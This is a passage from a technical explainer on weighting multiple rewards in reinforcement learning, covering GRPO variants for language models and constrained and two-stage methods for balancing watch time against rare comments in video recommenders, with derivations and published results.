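GRPO scores each of G answers to a prompt by how far its reward is above or below the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. G is typically between 4 and 16, and a program or a second model supplies the rewards. The group's average replaces a critic's prediction. A right answer to a math problem gets a small advantage if most of the group's answers are right, and a large one if it is the only right answer. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, so training makes the whole answer more or less likely. GRPO also uses clipping, a limit from PPO. Once training has moved a token's probability about 20% in the favored direction, moving it further doesn't improve the objective until the next batch of answers.

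With several rewards, engineers usually add them up before computing the advantage, so the reward with the largest spread has the most influence.

### Dividing each reward by its own spread

MO-GRPO reverses the order. It computes an advantage for each reward separately and then adds the results:

A_j = Σ_k (r_jk − mean_k) / σ_k

Here r_jk is answer j's score on reward k, and mean_k and σ_k are the group's average and standard deviation for that reward. Ichihara and colleagues proved that if K rewards are uncorrelated and the group is very large, each reward has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage. For two rewards that is 0.71, the same correlation we got in the earlier video example with a weight of 307 seconds per comment.

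They tested the method by training small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward, BLEURT, scores how well a translation preserves the meaning of a reference. The other, jReadability, scores how easy the text is for a learner of Japanese, and its scores varied more between answers. Under plain GRPO, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. It rewrote one passage in simpler English and scored 0.99 for readability.

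These are the Llama model's averages on the test set. The last column shows how often another language model, used as a judge, chose the translations over the untrained model's. Dr. GRPO is a variant that adds the rewards but skips the division by the standard deviation.

| Training | BLEURT | jReadability | Preferred by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
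| Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

MO-GRPO prevented the failure, but it improved readability by only 0.02. A similar failure occurred with Chinese. After GRPO training, 68.7% of the Llama model's outputs weren't in Chinese, compared with 14.7% before training and 5.6% with MO-GRPO.

Two simpler fixes worked nearly as well. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for text in the wrong language, plain GRPO's rate of non-Chinese output fell to 1.2%, and the judge preferred its translations 71.5% of the time, compared with 74.0% for MO-GRPO. Measuring each reward's mean and spread once, on older data, and using those constants throughout training also prevented the failure, though they warn that the constants may not suit other data. So most of the benefit seems to come from giving the rewards a sensible scale, which a fixed weight can also do.

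When rewards conflict, giving them equal influence can also leave the model almost unchanged. In a test of MO-GRPO on a Qwen model, one reward tended to favor long answers and the other favored matching a reference length. After training, the model scored 5.51 on the first reward, compared with 5.55 before training, and 0.44 on the second, compared with 0.42. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome for conflicting rewards, though a team that wanted better answers might disagree.

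### What adding first throws away

Researchers at NVIDIA arrived at almost the same formula while trying to solve a different problem. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, point out that normalizing a sum can erase the difference between meeting one goal and meeting two. Suppose the model writes two answers and there are two yes-or-no rewards. GRPO and GDPO give the two answers these advantages:

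| Rewards earned by the two answers | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |

GRPO treats all three cases alike. GDPO normalizes each reward before adding them, so an answer that beats its rival on both rewards gets twice the advantage of one that beats its rival on only one. GDPO then divides the totals by their spread across the whole batch of prompts, which keeps the updates about the same size regardless of the number of rewards.

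However, the method separates fewer cases than the paper suggests. Suppose three answers each earn a total of 1, where the first two earn one reward and the third earns the other. Each answer's two normalized advantages are equal and opposite, so they add up to zero and the method does not separate the answers, although Liu and colleagues say it would.

The first test was on tool calling, in which a model must choose a software function and fill in its arguments. One reward, from −3 to 3, measured whether the call was correct. The other was 1 if the output followed the required format and 0 otherwise. These are averages over five training runs of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters:

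| Training | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

With a 3-billion-parameter model, the gains over GRPO were smaller, at 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 in format.

The 0% is surprising, because dividing all of a group's totals by the same number doesn't change the proportions between rewards within that group. Liu and colleagues attribute it to unstable training. A more specific explanation is that the division changes how much each group counts. Suppose one group has four calls with the same format, two scoring 3 for correctness and two scoring −3. In a second group, all four calls are equally correct, but only one has the right format. Without the division, the largest advantage is 3 in the first group and 0.75 in the second. With the division, the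 largest advantages are 0.87 and 1.5. Dividing by the group's spread therefore gives format much more influence whenever correctness is tied.

The order in which models learn the two skills fits this explanation. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tracked both rewards during GRPO training on the same kind of task. Format started to improve quickly only after correctness leveled off, at about 25 to 30 steps.

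On math problems, Liu and colleagues rewarded correct answers and, separately, answers of at most 4,000 tokens. Before training, a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 29.8% on AIME, a hard math competition, but 91.5% of its answers were too long. Training with GRPO cut that share to 10.8%, but accuracy fell to 23.1%. With GDPO, 6.5% of answers were too long and accuracy was 29.4%. GDPO's lead over GRPO was smaller on easier tests, and GRPO was slightly more accurate on a few of them with the larger models.

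### Lowering a weight, or changing what earns the reward

Length was the easy goal in these math runs. Models earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while accuracy dipped. Liu and colleagues tried to protect accuracy in a 7-billion-parameter model by lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The share of overlong AIME answers rose clearly only at 0.25. At 0.75 and 0.5, it changed by at most 1.3 points, and not always in the expected direction.

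They conclude that a model tends to pursue the easier goal regardless of the weights. Lowering a goal's weight makes training push less strongly toward it, but if the model can meet that goal almost completely, the weaker push may still be enough.

Their remedy was to make the easy reward conditional on the hard one, so that a short answer earned the length reward only if it was also correct. These are the AIME results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

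| Length reward | Method | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Untrained) | | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| For any short answer | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| For any short answer | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Only if also correct | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Only if also correct | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the condition in place, lowering the weight on length also had a steadier effect. Every reduction allowed more long answers.

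This works because the model already solves many of the problems. A video platform could count watch time only on views that end in a comment, but at KuaiRand's comment rate it would then ignore watch time on 415 of every 416 views, making the watch-time signal as rare as comments.

### Rewards that rarely differ

GDPO gives each reward the same spread within a group, but only if the answers in that group differ on it. Over a batch of B prompts, a reward's squared advantages therefore add up to B · d · (G − 1), as shown earlier, where d is its active-group density. The factor G − 1 comes from dividing by the spread. If r_j is answer j's score in an active group and s is the standard deviation, with s² = Σ(r_j − mean)² / (G − 1), then

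Σ A_j² = Σ (r_j − mean)² / s² = G − 1

This holds for a reward of any size. Zheng and colleagues used it to derive a correction. Multiplying a reward's advantages by w multiplies its batch total by w², so matching the reward with the highest density, d_max, requires

w² · B · d · (G − 1) = B · d_max · (G − 1)

w = √(d_max / d)

(Zheng and colleagues write the densities as π_ref and π_k, but π already stands for the policy here.) Their method, DARA, recalculates the weight for every batch. In the math runs, they capped the weight at 5 so that a reward active in only a few groups couldn't dominate.

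Suppose a system could show a group of 16 videos to the same viewer in the same state, with a 0.24% chance of a comment on each. The share of groups with at least one comment would be 1 − 0.9976^16, or 3.8%. Watch time would vary within every group, so the weight on comments would be √(1/0.038), or about 5.1, just above the cap.

The 3.8% density is an upper limit, because Zheng and colleagues proved that using one average rate for all viewers overstates it. If 5% of viewers wrote all the comments, each at a rate of 4.8%, only 2.7% of groups would be active and the weight would be about 6.1.

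This weight can be converted into seconds of watch time. In a group of 16 with one comment, the comment reward has a standard deviation of 0.25, so a comment adds 1/0.25 = 4 units to the score. If watch time has a standard deviation of 15 seconds, a comment would be worth 60 seconds under GDPO. DARA's uncapped weight would raise that to about 309 seconds, almost the same as the 307 that gives the two signals equal spread in an ordinary mixed reward. By that standard, GDPO's division within groups undervalues a rare event, and DARA restores its value.

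Rewards with equal squared advantages can still contribute unequally to learning. If each active group moves the policy equally far on average before weighting, comments would contribute only about a fifth of what watch time does, even with a weight of 5.1, because only 3.8% of their groups are active (5.1 × 0.038). Under certain conditions, the paper's proof relates the squared advantages to the random variation in each reward's gradient. It also shows that the symmetric version of DARA increases the signal and its noise by the same factor. This gives comments more influence on the policy without adding information about them to each batch.

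### Faster compliance, lower accuracy

DARA comes in two versions. The symmetric one multiplies all of a reward's advantages by w, while the asymmetric one multiplies only the positive ones. If an answer is correct but too long, only the symmetric version magnifies the penalty for its length.

Zheng and colleagues tested both on math problems, again with one reward for correctness and one for answers of at most 4,000 tokens. The table shows when each method first kept 99% of its training answers within the limit, and how it did on separate test problems at step 50:

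| Model | Method | Step at 99% | Accuracy at step 50 | Too long at step 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | GDPO | 142 | 57.45% | 6.82% |
| DeepSeek 7B | DARA, asymmetric | 56 | 58.31% | 3.73% |
| DeepSeek 7B | DARA, symmetric | 50 | 55.96% | 1.09% |
| Qwen3 4B | GDPO | 111 | 60.82% | 7.64% |
| Qwen3 4B | DARA, asymmetric | 66 | 60.30% | 4.38% |
| Qwen3 4B | DARA, symmetric | 59 | 58.76% | 1.69% |

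The symmetric version was the fastest, but its accuracy was 1.5 to 2 points lower than GDPO's. The asymmetric version was nearly as fast and about as accurate as GDPO. Most of the gain came late. On the 4-billion-parameter model, all three methods reached 80% compliance at step 20, and their results began to differ only as violations became rare.

A fixed weight of 5 on length also sped up compliance, but it lowered accuracy more than DARA did. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the fixed weight gave 46.8% accuracy with 3.1% of answers overlong, compared with 48.0% and 4.2% for asymmetric DARA. Under the symmetric rule, accuracy was 0.7 points lower with the fixed weight, and the number of overlong answers hardly changed. So recalculating the weight helps somewhat.

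On tool calling, the format reward reached 0.8 at step 14 or 15 with DARA, step 19 with GDPO, and step 34 with GRPO. When Zheng and colleagues added a third reward, for brief reasoning, GDPO's format score dropped from 97.1% to 94.4%, while symmetric DARA's stayed near 97.5%.

These results are only indirectly relevant to comments. The length signal was sparse late in the math runs because almost every answer satisfied it, whereas comments are sparse because successes are rare. The density formula gives the same value for success rates of 1% and 99%, but the learning problems differ because a model that keeps 99% of its answers short has many more successful examples to learn from than one that succeeds 1% of the time.

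### Should a nearly mastered reward count for more or less?

Three other methods from 2026 also set the weights automatically, and they disagree with DARA about rewards that the model has nearly mastered.

SAW, a method from He and colleagues, weights each normalized reward by its coefficient of variation (its standard deviation divided by its mean). A reward therefore gets less weight once most answers score well on it. He and colleagues argue that the remaining differences are mostly noise. In their example with four answers, scores on a nearly learned reward differ by only 0.05, but GDPO turns these differences into advantages of ±1.41, close to the ±1.73 of a reward the model is still learning. The noise then reverses the order of two answers.

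*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adjusts each reward's weight according to its remaining room for improvement. If a reward's average is a fraction s of the way from its minimum to its maximum, the method, SA-MRPO, multiplies that reward's weight by (1 − s) raised to an adjustable power.

Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, weight each normalized reward by its standard deviation within the group. Writing λ_k for the designer's chosen weight, the calculation is

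λ_k σ_k · (r_jk − mean_k) / σ_k = λ_k (r_jk − mean_k)

The two standard deviations cancel, which leaves the ordinary mixed reward minus its average. DVAO then divides the total by Σ λ_k σ_k instead of by the standard deviation of the sum. This division changes how much each group counts, but the rewards within a group keep the same proportions as in a plain sum.

The next table applies these rules to two illustrative cases. The first is the video example, with a group of 16 that contains one comment. The second pairs a length rule that 99% of answers satisfy with a correctness reward that half of them earn.

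| Method | Implied value of a comment | Weight on the length rule (correctness = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum with λ = 1, or DVAO | 1 s | 0.48 |
| GDPO | 60 s | 1 |
| SA-MRPO | about 70 s | 0.05 |
| DARA, without the cap | about 310 s | 2.6 |
| SAW | about 1,060 s | 0.10 |

The SA-MRPO calculation uses a power of 0.75 and assumes a maximum watch time of 60 seconds. All of these methods are meant to spare engineers from choosing a weight, yet they make a comment worth anywhere from one second to almost 18 minutes of watch time. In the earlier example, the policy preferred the cooking clip only if a comment was worth more than 833 seconds. It would therefore prefer the cooking clip under SAW and the football clip under the other methods.

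DARA gives the nearly mastered length rule about 50 times as much weight as SA-MRPO does. The extra weight makes sense if the reward is a firm rule, because each remaining failure is a real violation. If the reward is instead a learned score that drifts between 0.95 and 1, He and colleagues are probably right to call the differences noise. In experiments on math tests, SA-MRPO was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons but produced more overlong answers in 10 of them, although never more than 1.7%.

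Wang and colleagues also ran most of these methods against each other, training a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model two or three times with each. Accuracy is the average over four math tests:

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| DVAO | 40.0% | 508 |
| GD²PO | 39.5% | 478 |
| SAW | 47.4% | 855 |
| SA-MRPO | 49.9% | 856 |

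The lead over SAW is about as large as the variation between training runs. SAW and SA-MRPO also wrote much longer answers than GDPO, so part of their accuracy gain comes from a looser limit on length.

The rankings aren't consistent across papers. Jiang and colleagues found that GDPO reduced a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's math accuracy from 25.8% to 13.4%, while DVAO raised it to 42.2% and a plain weighted sum raised it to 39.0%. When Zheng and colleagues ran GDPO and DVAO, their scores were within 1.5 points of each other on all three models. Differences in models and settings seem to matter more than the choice of rule. In both Wang's and Jiang's comparisons, the new method came first.

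*GD²PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the remaining method in the table, filters answers instead of weighting rewards. It discards an answer if one reward gives it a positive advantage and another gives it a negative one, then scales down each prompt's update according to the share of answers discarded. A softer version discards only answers whose advantages largely cancel.

The strict version would work poorly for comments. In a group with no comments, every comment advantage is zero, so there is no conflict and watch time has its full effect. In a group with one comment, the other 15 videos have slightly negative comment advantages, and the filter removes those with above-average watch time. If that is about half the group, the update shrinks by about half, and these are the only groups that contain any information about comments. The filter would also remove the video that got the comment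 if the viewer watched it for less than the group's average time.

Zheng and colleagues also mention RVPO, by Montero and colleagues, which combines rewards with a soft minimum. This emphasizes whichever rewards have low scores.

### When the division magnifies luck

Dividing by a small spread is risky even with a single reward. *TRiMS* (Bian, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trained models to reason more briefly by cutting off long answers, which made correct ones scarce. In a group of 16 with one correct answer, the standard deviation is 0.25, and the correct answer's advantage is (1 − 1/16)/0.25 = 3.75. This is the largest advantage a yes-or-no reward can produce in a group of that size, and it goes to an answer that may have been a lucky guess.

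Bian and colleagues argue that such large advantages change the policy too abruptly, so token probabilities soon reach the clipping limit, which wastes much of the signal. They still subtracted each group's average but divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which halved the maximum advantage to 1.88. Accuracy on one math test then stayed above 10%, whereas it fell below 5% for a time when they divided by each group's standard deviation, as is usual, and the training reward dropped sharply around step 280. Both accuracy figures are far below the 71% that their finished 1.5-billion-parameter model scored on the same test, so this comparison may not represent training that is going well.

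The objection is stronger for DARA, which can multiply the advantage of a lone success by another factor of 5. In the video example, the advantage of the only comment in a group would go from 3.75 to 18.75. After the final normalization across the batch, it would still be about 14 times the size of a typical advantage. The cap and the clipping limit the damage. Zheng and colleagues reported no collapse, but neither of their rewards depended on chance as much as comments do.

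The remedy from TRiMS, dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, wouldn't help here. It works when successes are scarce in some groups and common in others, because the batch then has a large standard deviation. Comments are scarce in every group, so their standard deviation across the batch is 0.049, compared with 0.25 in a group with one comment. Dividing by the batch value would raise that comment's advantage from 3.75 to about 19.

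### Can recommenders use these methods?

These experiments used language models, which can answer the same prompt 16 times. A video app can't show 16 videos to the same viewer in the same state and record what happens after each, because watching one changes the viewer's state.

The platform could normalize across many viewers, as the robot designers did across a training batch. But in GRPO, subtracting the group average also removes the effect of easy and hard prompts. Across different viewers, a critic has to correct for such differences by predicting, for example, that one person usually watches for 30 seconds and another for 5. If the platform only wants the two signals to have equal spread, it can calculate a fixed weight from its logs, such as the 307 seconds per comment in the example. The experiment by Ichihara and colleagues with constants from older data suggests that a fixed weight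 would give much of the benefit, as long as engineers update it when viewing habits change.

Another option is to score the alternatives with a model. Generative recommenders, which produce candidate videos much as a language model produces words, make this practical. Kuaishou's OneRec-V2 did this in the live test with fused objectives described earlier, but that test doesn't show whether normalizing each objective separately would have worked better. ByteDance's offline comparison in OneTrans-GSR comes closer to testing this.

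Using predicted scores also makes DARA's density correction almost unnecessary, because a model gives each candidate a slightly different chance of a comment, so nearly every group is active. But dividing by the spread then gives comments much more weight. Suppose the predicted comment rates of 16 candidates have a standard deviation of 0.02 percentage points, and their predicted watch times have a standard deviation of 2 seconds. After both are scaled to equal spread, one expected comment counts as much as 2/0.0002, or 10,000, seconds of watch time. That is nearly three hours, compared with 60 seconds when the same formula was applied to real comments. If much of the variation in predicted comment rates is error, the policy will learn to follow those errors as closely as it follows watch time.

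## Can the rare signal be protected by a constraint or by a policy of its own?

Every rescaling rule implies an exchange rate between comments and seconds of watch time, even if nobody chose it deliberately. With a constraint, the designer instead states the fewest interactions they will accept, and the system maximises watch time within that limit. Researchers call this a constrained decision process. If J_l(π) and J_i(π) are the expected watch-time and interaction returns of a policy π over a session, the problem is

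maximise J_l(π) subject to J_i(π) ≥ C

where C is the minimum. With several rare signals, each has its own minimum. Cai and colleagues describe Kuaishou's problem in this form, although the method they built enforces something different.

### Turning a minimum into a weight

The standard way to solve such a problem is to attach a price to breaking the limit. The resulting expression is the Lagrangian:

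L(π, λ) = J_l(π) + λ(J_i(π) − C), with λ ≥ 0

Suppose an opponent chooses λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy falls short of the minimum, the bracket is negative, and the opponent can lower L without limit by raising λ. If the policy meets the minimum, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves only watch time in L. The policy with the highest L against this opponent is therefore the one with the most watch time among those that meet the minimum.

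In practice, algorithms look for the policy and the price together. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, proposed a method, RCPO, that updates three things at different speeds. The critic learns fastest, the policy more slowly, and λ slowest of all. The price follows the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − J_i))

where η is a small step size. If the policy gets too few comments, λ rises, and if it gets more than enough, λ falls. (Tessler and colleagues wrote the rule for a cost that must stay below a maximum, which only reverses the signs.)

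If λ never changes, the term −λC is a constant and has no effect on which policy is best. With one discount factor for both signals, the rest of the Lagrangian is

J_l(π) + λJ_i(π) = E[Σ γ^t (l_t + λi_t)]

which is the return of the mixed reward. All that distinguishes RCPO from an ordinary weighted sum is the rule that adjusts λ, which Cai and colleagues left out because they found the minimum hard to specify.

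The minimum could be set at the current level. A platform could require at least as many comments per view as its default ranker gets in a control group on the same day. This would prevent losses but would not require any gains, such as the 5% increase in shares from the policy trained on interactions alone in Kuaishou's test. To set a higher minimum, the designer has to guess how much improvement is possible.

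Checking whether a signal meets its minimum is fairly easy, even when the signal is rare. At KuaiRand's comment rate, detecting a 5% drop takes about 665,000 views, or roughly a day of viewing by 1,700 of the dataset's users. Finding out which videos would bring the comments back is much harder, and raising λ doesn't supply more comments to learn from.

### How well does an adjustable weight work?

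Tessler and colleagues tested RCPO on six simulated robots, which had to move forward while keeping average motor torque below 25% to spare the motors. They compared it with fixed penalties. Each cell gives the average torque, then the reward:

| Robot | λ = 0.00001 | λ = 0.1 | Adjusted λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 37.4%, 65 | 32.8%, 17 | 24.0%, 73 |
| Walker | 28.4%, 3,199 | 13.6%, 824 | 25.2%, 592 |
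| Hopper | 31.4%, 1,768 | 15.7%, 866 | 26.0%, 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.1%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 24.3%, 606 |
| Half-cheetah | 40.8%, 2,462 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Ant | 35.9%, 1,233 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 15.2%, 1,032 |

With the adjusted weight, three robots slightly exceeded the limit and the others stayed within it. A fixed weight that suited one robot could be useless on another. With λ = 0.1, the ant walked well but the half-cheetah stopped moving.

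However, the experiment doesn't show that fixed weights can't work. Tessler and colleagues tried no value between 0.00001 and 0.1, a ten-thousandfold gap, and a good value for the half-cheetah probably lies in that gap. The walker results also suggest that an adjustable weight can hurt performance. With no penalty at all, the walker used 24.6% torque, within the limit, and earned a reward of 3,364, more than five times what it earned with RCPO.

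Torque is also a dense signal. The signal in Tessler and colleagues' other experiment is closer to rare. A simulated Mars rover had to cross a grid without hitting rocks, with crashes limited to 1% of attempts in one version and 50% in the other. RCPO learned faster and more steadily than a version of the Lagrangian method without a critic. But at the 1% limit, each evaluation of 1,024 attempts would include only about ten crashes, so the measured crash rate would typically be off by about 30%.

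Tessler and colleagues proved that RCPO settles on a policy that meets the limit, but not that this policy has the highest reward. The proof also assumes that a policy already meets the limit whenever small changes to it can't reduce the violation any further. That assumption is demanding for comments, because if a policy shows only videos that almost nobody comments on, small changes make little visible difference, and training may stall before the policy meets the limit.

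### When no fixed weight gives the right policy

Even with perfect learning, a fixed weight may not produce the best policy under the constraint. In the earlier example, the football clip brings 14 seconds and comments on 0.12% of views, while the cooking clip brings 12 seconds and comments on 0.36%. If the platform requires comments on at least 0.24% of views, the best policy shows each clip half the time, which gives 13 seconds and exactly 0.24%.

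The mixed reward switches from football to cooking at the same weight as before, about 833 seconds per comment:

| Weight λ (seconds per comment) | Best policy for the mixed reward | Watch time | Comment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 833 | Always football | 14 s | 0.12%, too low |
| Exactly 833 | Any mixture | 12 to 14 s | 0.12% to 0.36% |
| Above 833 | Always cooking | 12 s | 0.36% |

No weight makes the even mixture the only best policy. At a weight of 833 seconds, it ties with every other policy. In general, with one reward and a finite number of states and actions, at least one best policy always chooses a single action in each state, whereas a constrained problem may require choosing actions at random.

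An adjustable weight doesn't fully solve this. If λ drops below 833, the policy moves toward football, comments fall below the minimum and λ rises again. The policy can swing back and forth between the clips, even if its average over time is about right. If a team then freezes the policy, as Kuaishou did before its one-day test, the policy could be at either end of the swing.

A large platform would probably lose little from this. The weight at which cooking overtakes football varies by viewer. It might be 200 seconds for someone who often discusses recipes and 3,000 for someone who never comments. As λ rises, the policy switches a few viewers at a time, so the overall comment rate changes almost smoothly. Some fixed weight will then come very close to any achievable minimum, but finding that weight and keeping it up to date is difficult.

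### Training a policy for the rare signal first

Kuaishou's two-stage method limits the distance between two policies instead of requiring a minimum number of interactions. The first stage trains an auxiliary policy on the rare signal alone. The second stage trains another policy for watch time but keeps it close to the auxiliary policy. Cai and colleagues call the method a two-stage constrained actor-critic, where "actor" means the policy.

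The distance is the KL divergence. In a given state it is

KL(π‖π_i) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π_i(a))

where the sum runs over all actions a. It is zero if the two policies are identical. It becomes very large if the new policy often chooses actions that the auxiliary policy π_i almost never chooses.

Suppose there are several auxiliary policies π₁, π₂ and so on, one for each rare signal. The second stage maximises the expected watch-time advantage, Σ π(a)A(a), while keeping the KL divergence from each π_k below a limit ε_k. Giving each limit a multiplier λ_k, and adding a multiplier ν so that the probabilities sum to 1, produces the Lagrangian

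Σ π(a)A(a) − Σ_k λ_k(KL(π‖π_k) − ε_k) − ν(Σ π(a) − 1)

At the best policy, a small change in the probability of any action makes no difference, so the derivative with respect to each π(a) is zero:

A(a) − Σ_k λ_k(log π(a) − log π_k(a) + 1) − ν = 0

Let Λ be the sum of all the λ_k. Solving for log π(a) gives

log π(a) = Σ_k (λ_k/Λ) log π_k(a) + A(a)/Λ + constant

The constant is the same for every action. Taking the exponential of both sides yields the formula that Cai and colleagues use:

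π*(a) ∝ Π_k π_k(a)^(λ_k/Λ) · exp(A(a)/Λ)

The product is a weighted geometric mean of the auxiliary policies. The exponential then raises the probability of videos that hold attention longer than expected. As before, λ is the strength of the pull toward the auxiliary policies.

For a numerical example, take two videos and one auxiliary policy that shows them with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. The watch-time advantages are +1 and −1. With λ = 1, the unscaled values are 0.2 × e = 0.544 and 0.8 × e⁻¹ = 0.294. Dividing each by their sum gives

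(0.65, 0.35)

With λ = 10, the values are 0.221 and 0.724, which gives

(0.23, 0.77)

The weak pull lets watch time reverse the auxiliary policy's preference, while the strong pull leaves it almost unchanged.

### Why this might help with a rare signal

With one auxiliary policy, the second stage can also be written as an ordinary weighted sum. Expanding the KL term shows that the method maximises the expected value of

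A(a) + λ log π_i(a)

plus a bonus for keeping the choice random. In a mixed reward, λ multiplies an event that is zero on nearly every view. Here it multiplies the log-probability of the video under the auxiliary policy, which the system can calculate for every video it shows. In the example, the two log-probabilities are −1.61 and −0.22. They favor the second video on every view, whether or not anyone comments.

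The first stage still has to learn from real comments, which are as rare for it as for any other method, but it learns without the noise from watch time. In the earlier example of two clips that differed only in their comment rates, removing that noise cut the number of views needed almost a thousandfold. Training the auxiliary policy separately achieves this reduction, and the second stage then passes on what that policy learned.

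The method still depends on the units of the reward. The exponential depends on A/Λ, so measuring watch time in minutes instead of seconds would have the same effect as making the pull 60 times stronger. Cai and colleagues also set λ directly rather than choosing a maximum distance ε and finding the λ that satisfies it. In the numerical example, λ = 1 corresponds to a divergence of about 0.47 and λ = 10 to about 0.003, and neither value would mean much to someone deciding how many comments the platform needs.

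### Results at Kuaishou

The two versions of the paper give slightly different live results for the two-stage policy, measured against the default ranker:

| Version | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | +0.336% | +3.324% | +1.785% | −0.618% |
| 2023 | +0.379% | +3.376% | +1.733% | −0.619% |

By Kuaishou's rule of thumb, the gains in watch time, shares and downloads are significant, but the loss of comments is not. The two-stage policy's gain in shares was about 1.7 percentage points smaller than that of the policy trained on interactions alone, but its watch time was at least 0.2 points higher. At VK's rates of viewing and sharing, the 2022 figures imply that this difference is a net gain if a share is worth less than about 430 seconds of watch time.

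The two-stage policy did better than the mixed-reward policy on all four measures, so on these figures it would have earned more of the mixed reward at any positive weight. This suggests that training on the mixed reward failed to find the best policy for that reward, which the comparison with the interaction-only policy couldn't show. However, the lead in watch time is well within the noise, at 0.03 points in 2022 and 0.07 in 2023. If the unreported weight was small, the mixed-reward policy may still have earned more of the mixed reward.

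The two-stage policy also benefited from more training, because it built on a policy already trained on another group of users. During its own training, shares rose first, then watch time. Cai and colleagues note in their 2023 paper that interactions declined slightly during this process. If the balance between these measures was still changing when they froze the policy, the published figures partly depend on when they stopped training.

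In the offline test on KuaiRand, the method used a separate auxiliary policy for each of four signals. These are the estimated results next to those of a policy that imitates the logged recommendations, with events given per 10,000 views:

| Signal | Imitation | Two-stage | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 5,338 | 5,570 | +4.4% |
| Likes | 123.1 | 146.2 | +18.8% |
| Comments | 32.25 | 37.28 | +15.6% |
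| Hate (lower is better) | 2.304 | 1.870 | −18.8% |
| Watch-time score | 12.85 | 13.14 | +2.2% |

The two-stage policy also beat the mixed policies, whether they used one critic or several, on all five measures, but some of these leads are tiny. It got 2.8% more comments than the mixed policy with one critic, a difference that would take about 3 million equally weighted views per policy to confirm. Under DCG, the paper's second metric, most of the improvement over imitation disappears. Comments rose by 2.5%, likes by 1.9% and watch time by 0.4%, which is about the same watch time as an ordinary supervised model's.

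### What happens when the pull is too strong

Cai and colleagues varied λ from 0.00001 to 0.1 on KuaiRand, using the same value for all four signals. As expected, watch time fell as λ increased. Interactions were highest at 0.0001, so a very strong pull toward policies trained on interactions led to fewer interactions. Cai and colleagues explain only that overly strong constraints interfere with learning.

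One possible reason is that, as the pull grows, the policy given by the formula approaches the normalized geometric mean of the auxiliary policies, which may not suit any single signal. Suppose a policy trained on likes shows three videos with probabilities 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and one trained on comments uses 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80. Their normalized geometric mean is 0.36, 0.27 and 0.36, so the best video for each signal appears less than half as often as under that signal's own policy.

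The auxiliary policies may also be poor, since a signal as rare as "hate" gives them little to learn from, and a strong pull toward them makes the main policy copy their mistakes. The test on hotel reviews, where no rating was rare, fits this explanation. Cai and colleagues found that a stronger pull improved six of the seven secondary ratings, even at values of λ up to 10,000.

Using one λ for every signal keeps tuning simple. Cai and colleagues expect separate values to work better, but tuning them would bring back the large search that they designed the method to avoid.

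### Closeness doesn't guarantee comments

The original problem required a minimum number of interactions. The two-stage method instead limits the policy's distance from another policy, and a policy can stay within that limit without reaching the minimum number of interactions.

Suppose the two videos in the numerical example are the football and cooking clips, with comment rates of 0.12% and 0.36%. The auxiliary policy, which shows cooking 80% of the time, gets comments on 0.31% of views. With λ = 10, the final policy gets 0.30%. With λ = 1, it gets 0.20%, which is below the required 0.24% and worse than choosing a clip by tossing a coin. The designer needs λ = 1.44 to meet the minimum exactly, and can find this value only by measuring the comment rate and adjusting λ.

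A general guarantee exists but is weak for rare events. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, limits how much two policies' choices can differ for a given KL divergence. If no video gets comments on more than 1% of views, the loss of comments on a single view is at most

0.01 × √(ε/2)

To guarantee that KuaiRand's comment rate falls by no more than a tenth, ε must be below about 0.0012. That is smaller than even the divergence at λ = 10 in the example, where watch time had hardly any influence. The guarantee is weaker still over a whole session, because a different choice now also changes which situations come later.

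The limit can also be too strict. If the auxiliary policy never shows a video, π_i(a) is zero, so the final policy can never show it, however long people would watch it. Showing many of these videos might not lower the comment rate.

Each signal that needs protection requires its own trained policy. Kuaishou avoided this in the live test by counting all interactions as one signal, which left comments without specific protection. A platform would also have to keep retraining the auxiliary policies, because a policy trained only on last month's videos pulls the system toward outdated choices.

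### Limiting how far each signal can move the policy

Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, also combine policies rather than rewards, but they train everything together. Their method, MO-MPO, repeats three steps:

1. A separate critic for each signal estimates Q_k(s, a), the expected return for signal k after each action under the current policy.
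2. For each signal, the system calculates an improved policy, q_k(a|s) ∝ π_old(a|s) · exp(Q_k(s, a)/η_k). It chooses η_k so that the average KL divergence between q_k and the current policy reaches a set limit, ε_k.
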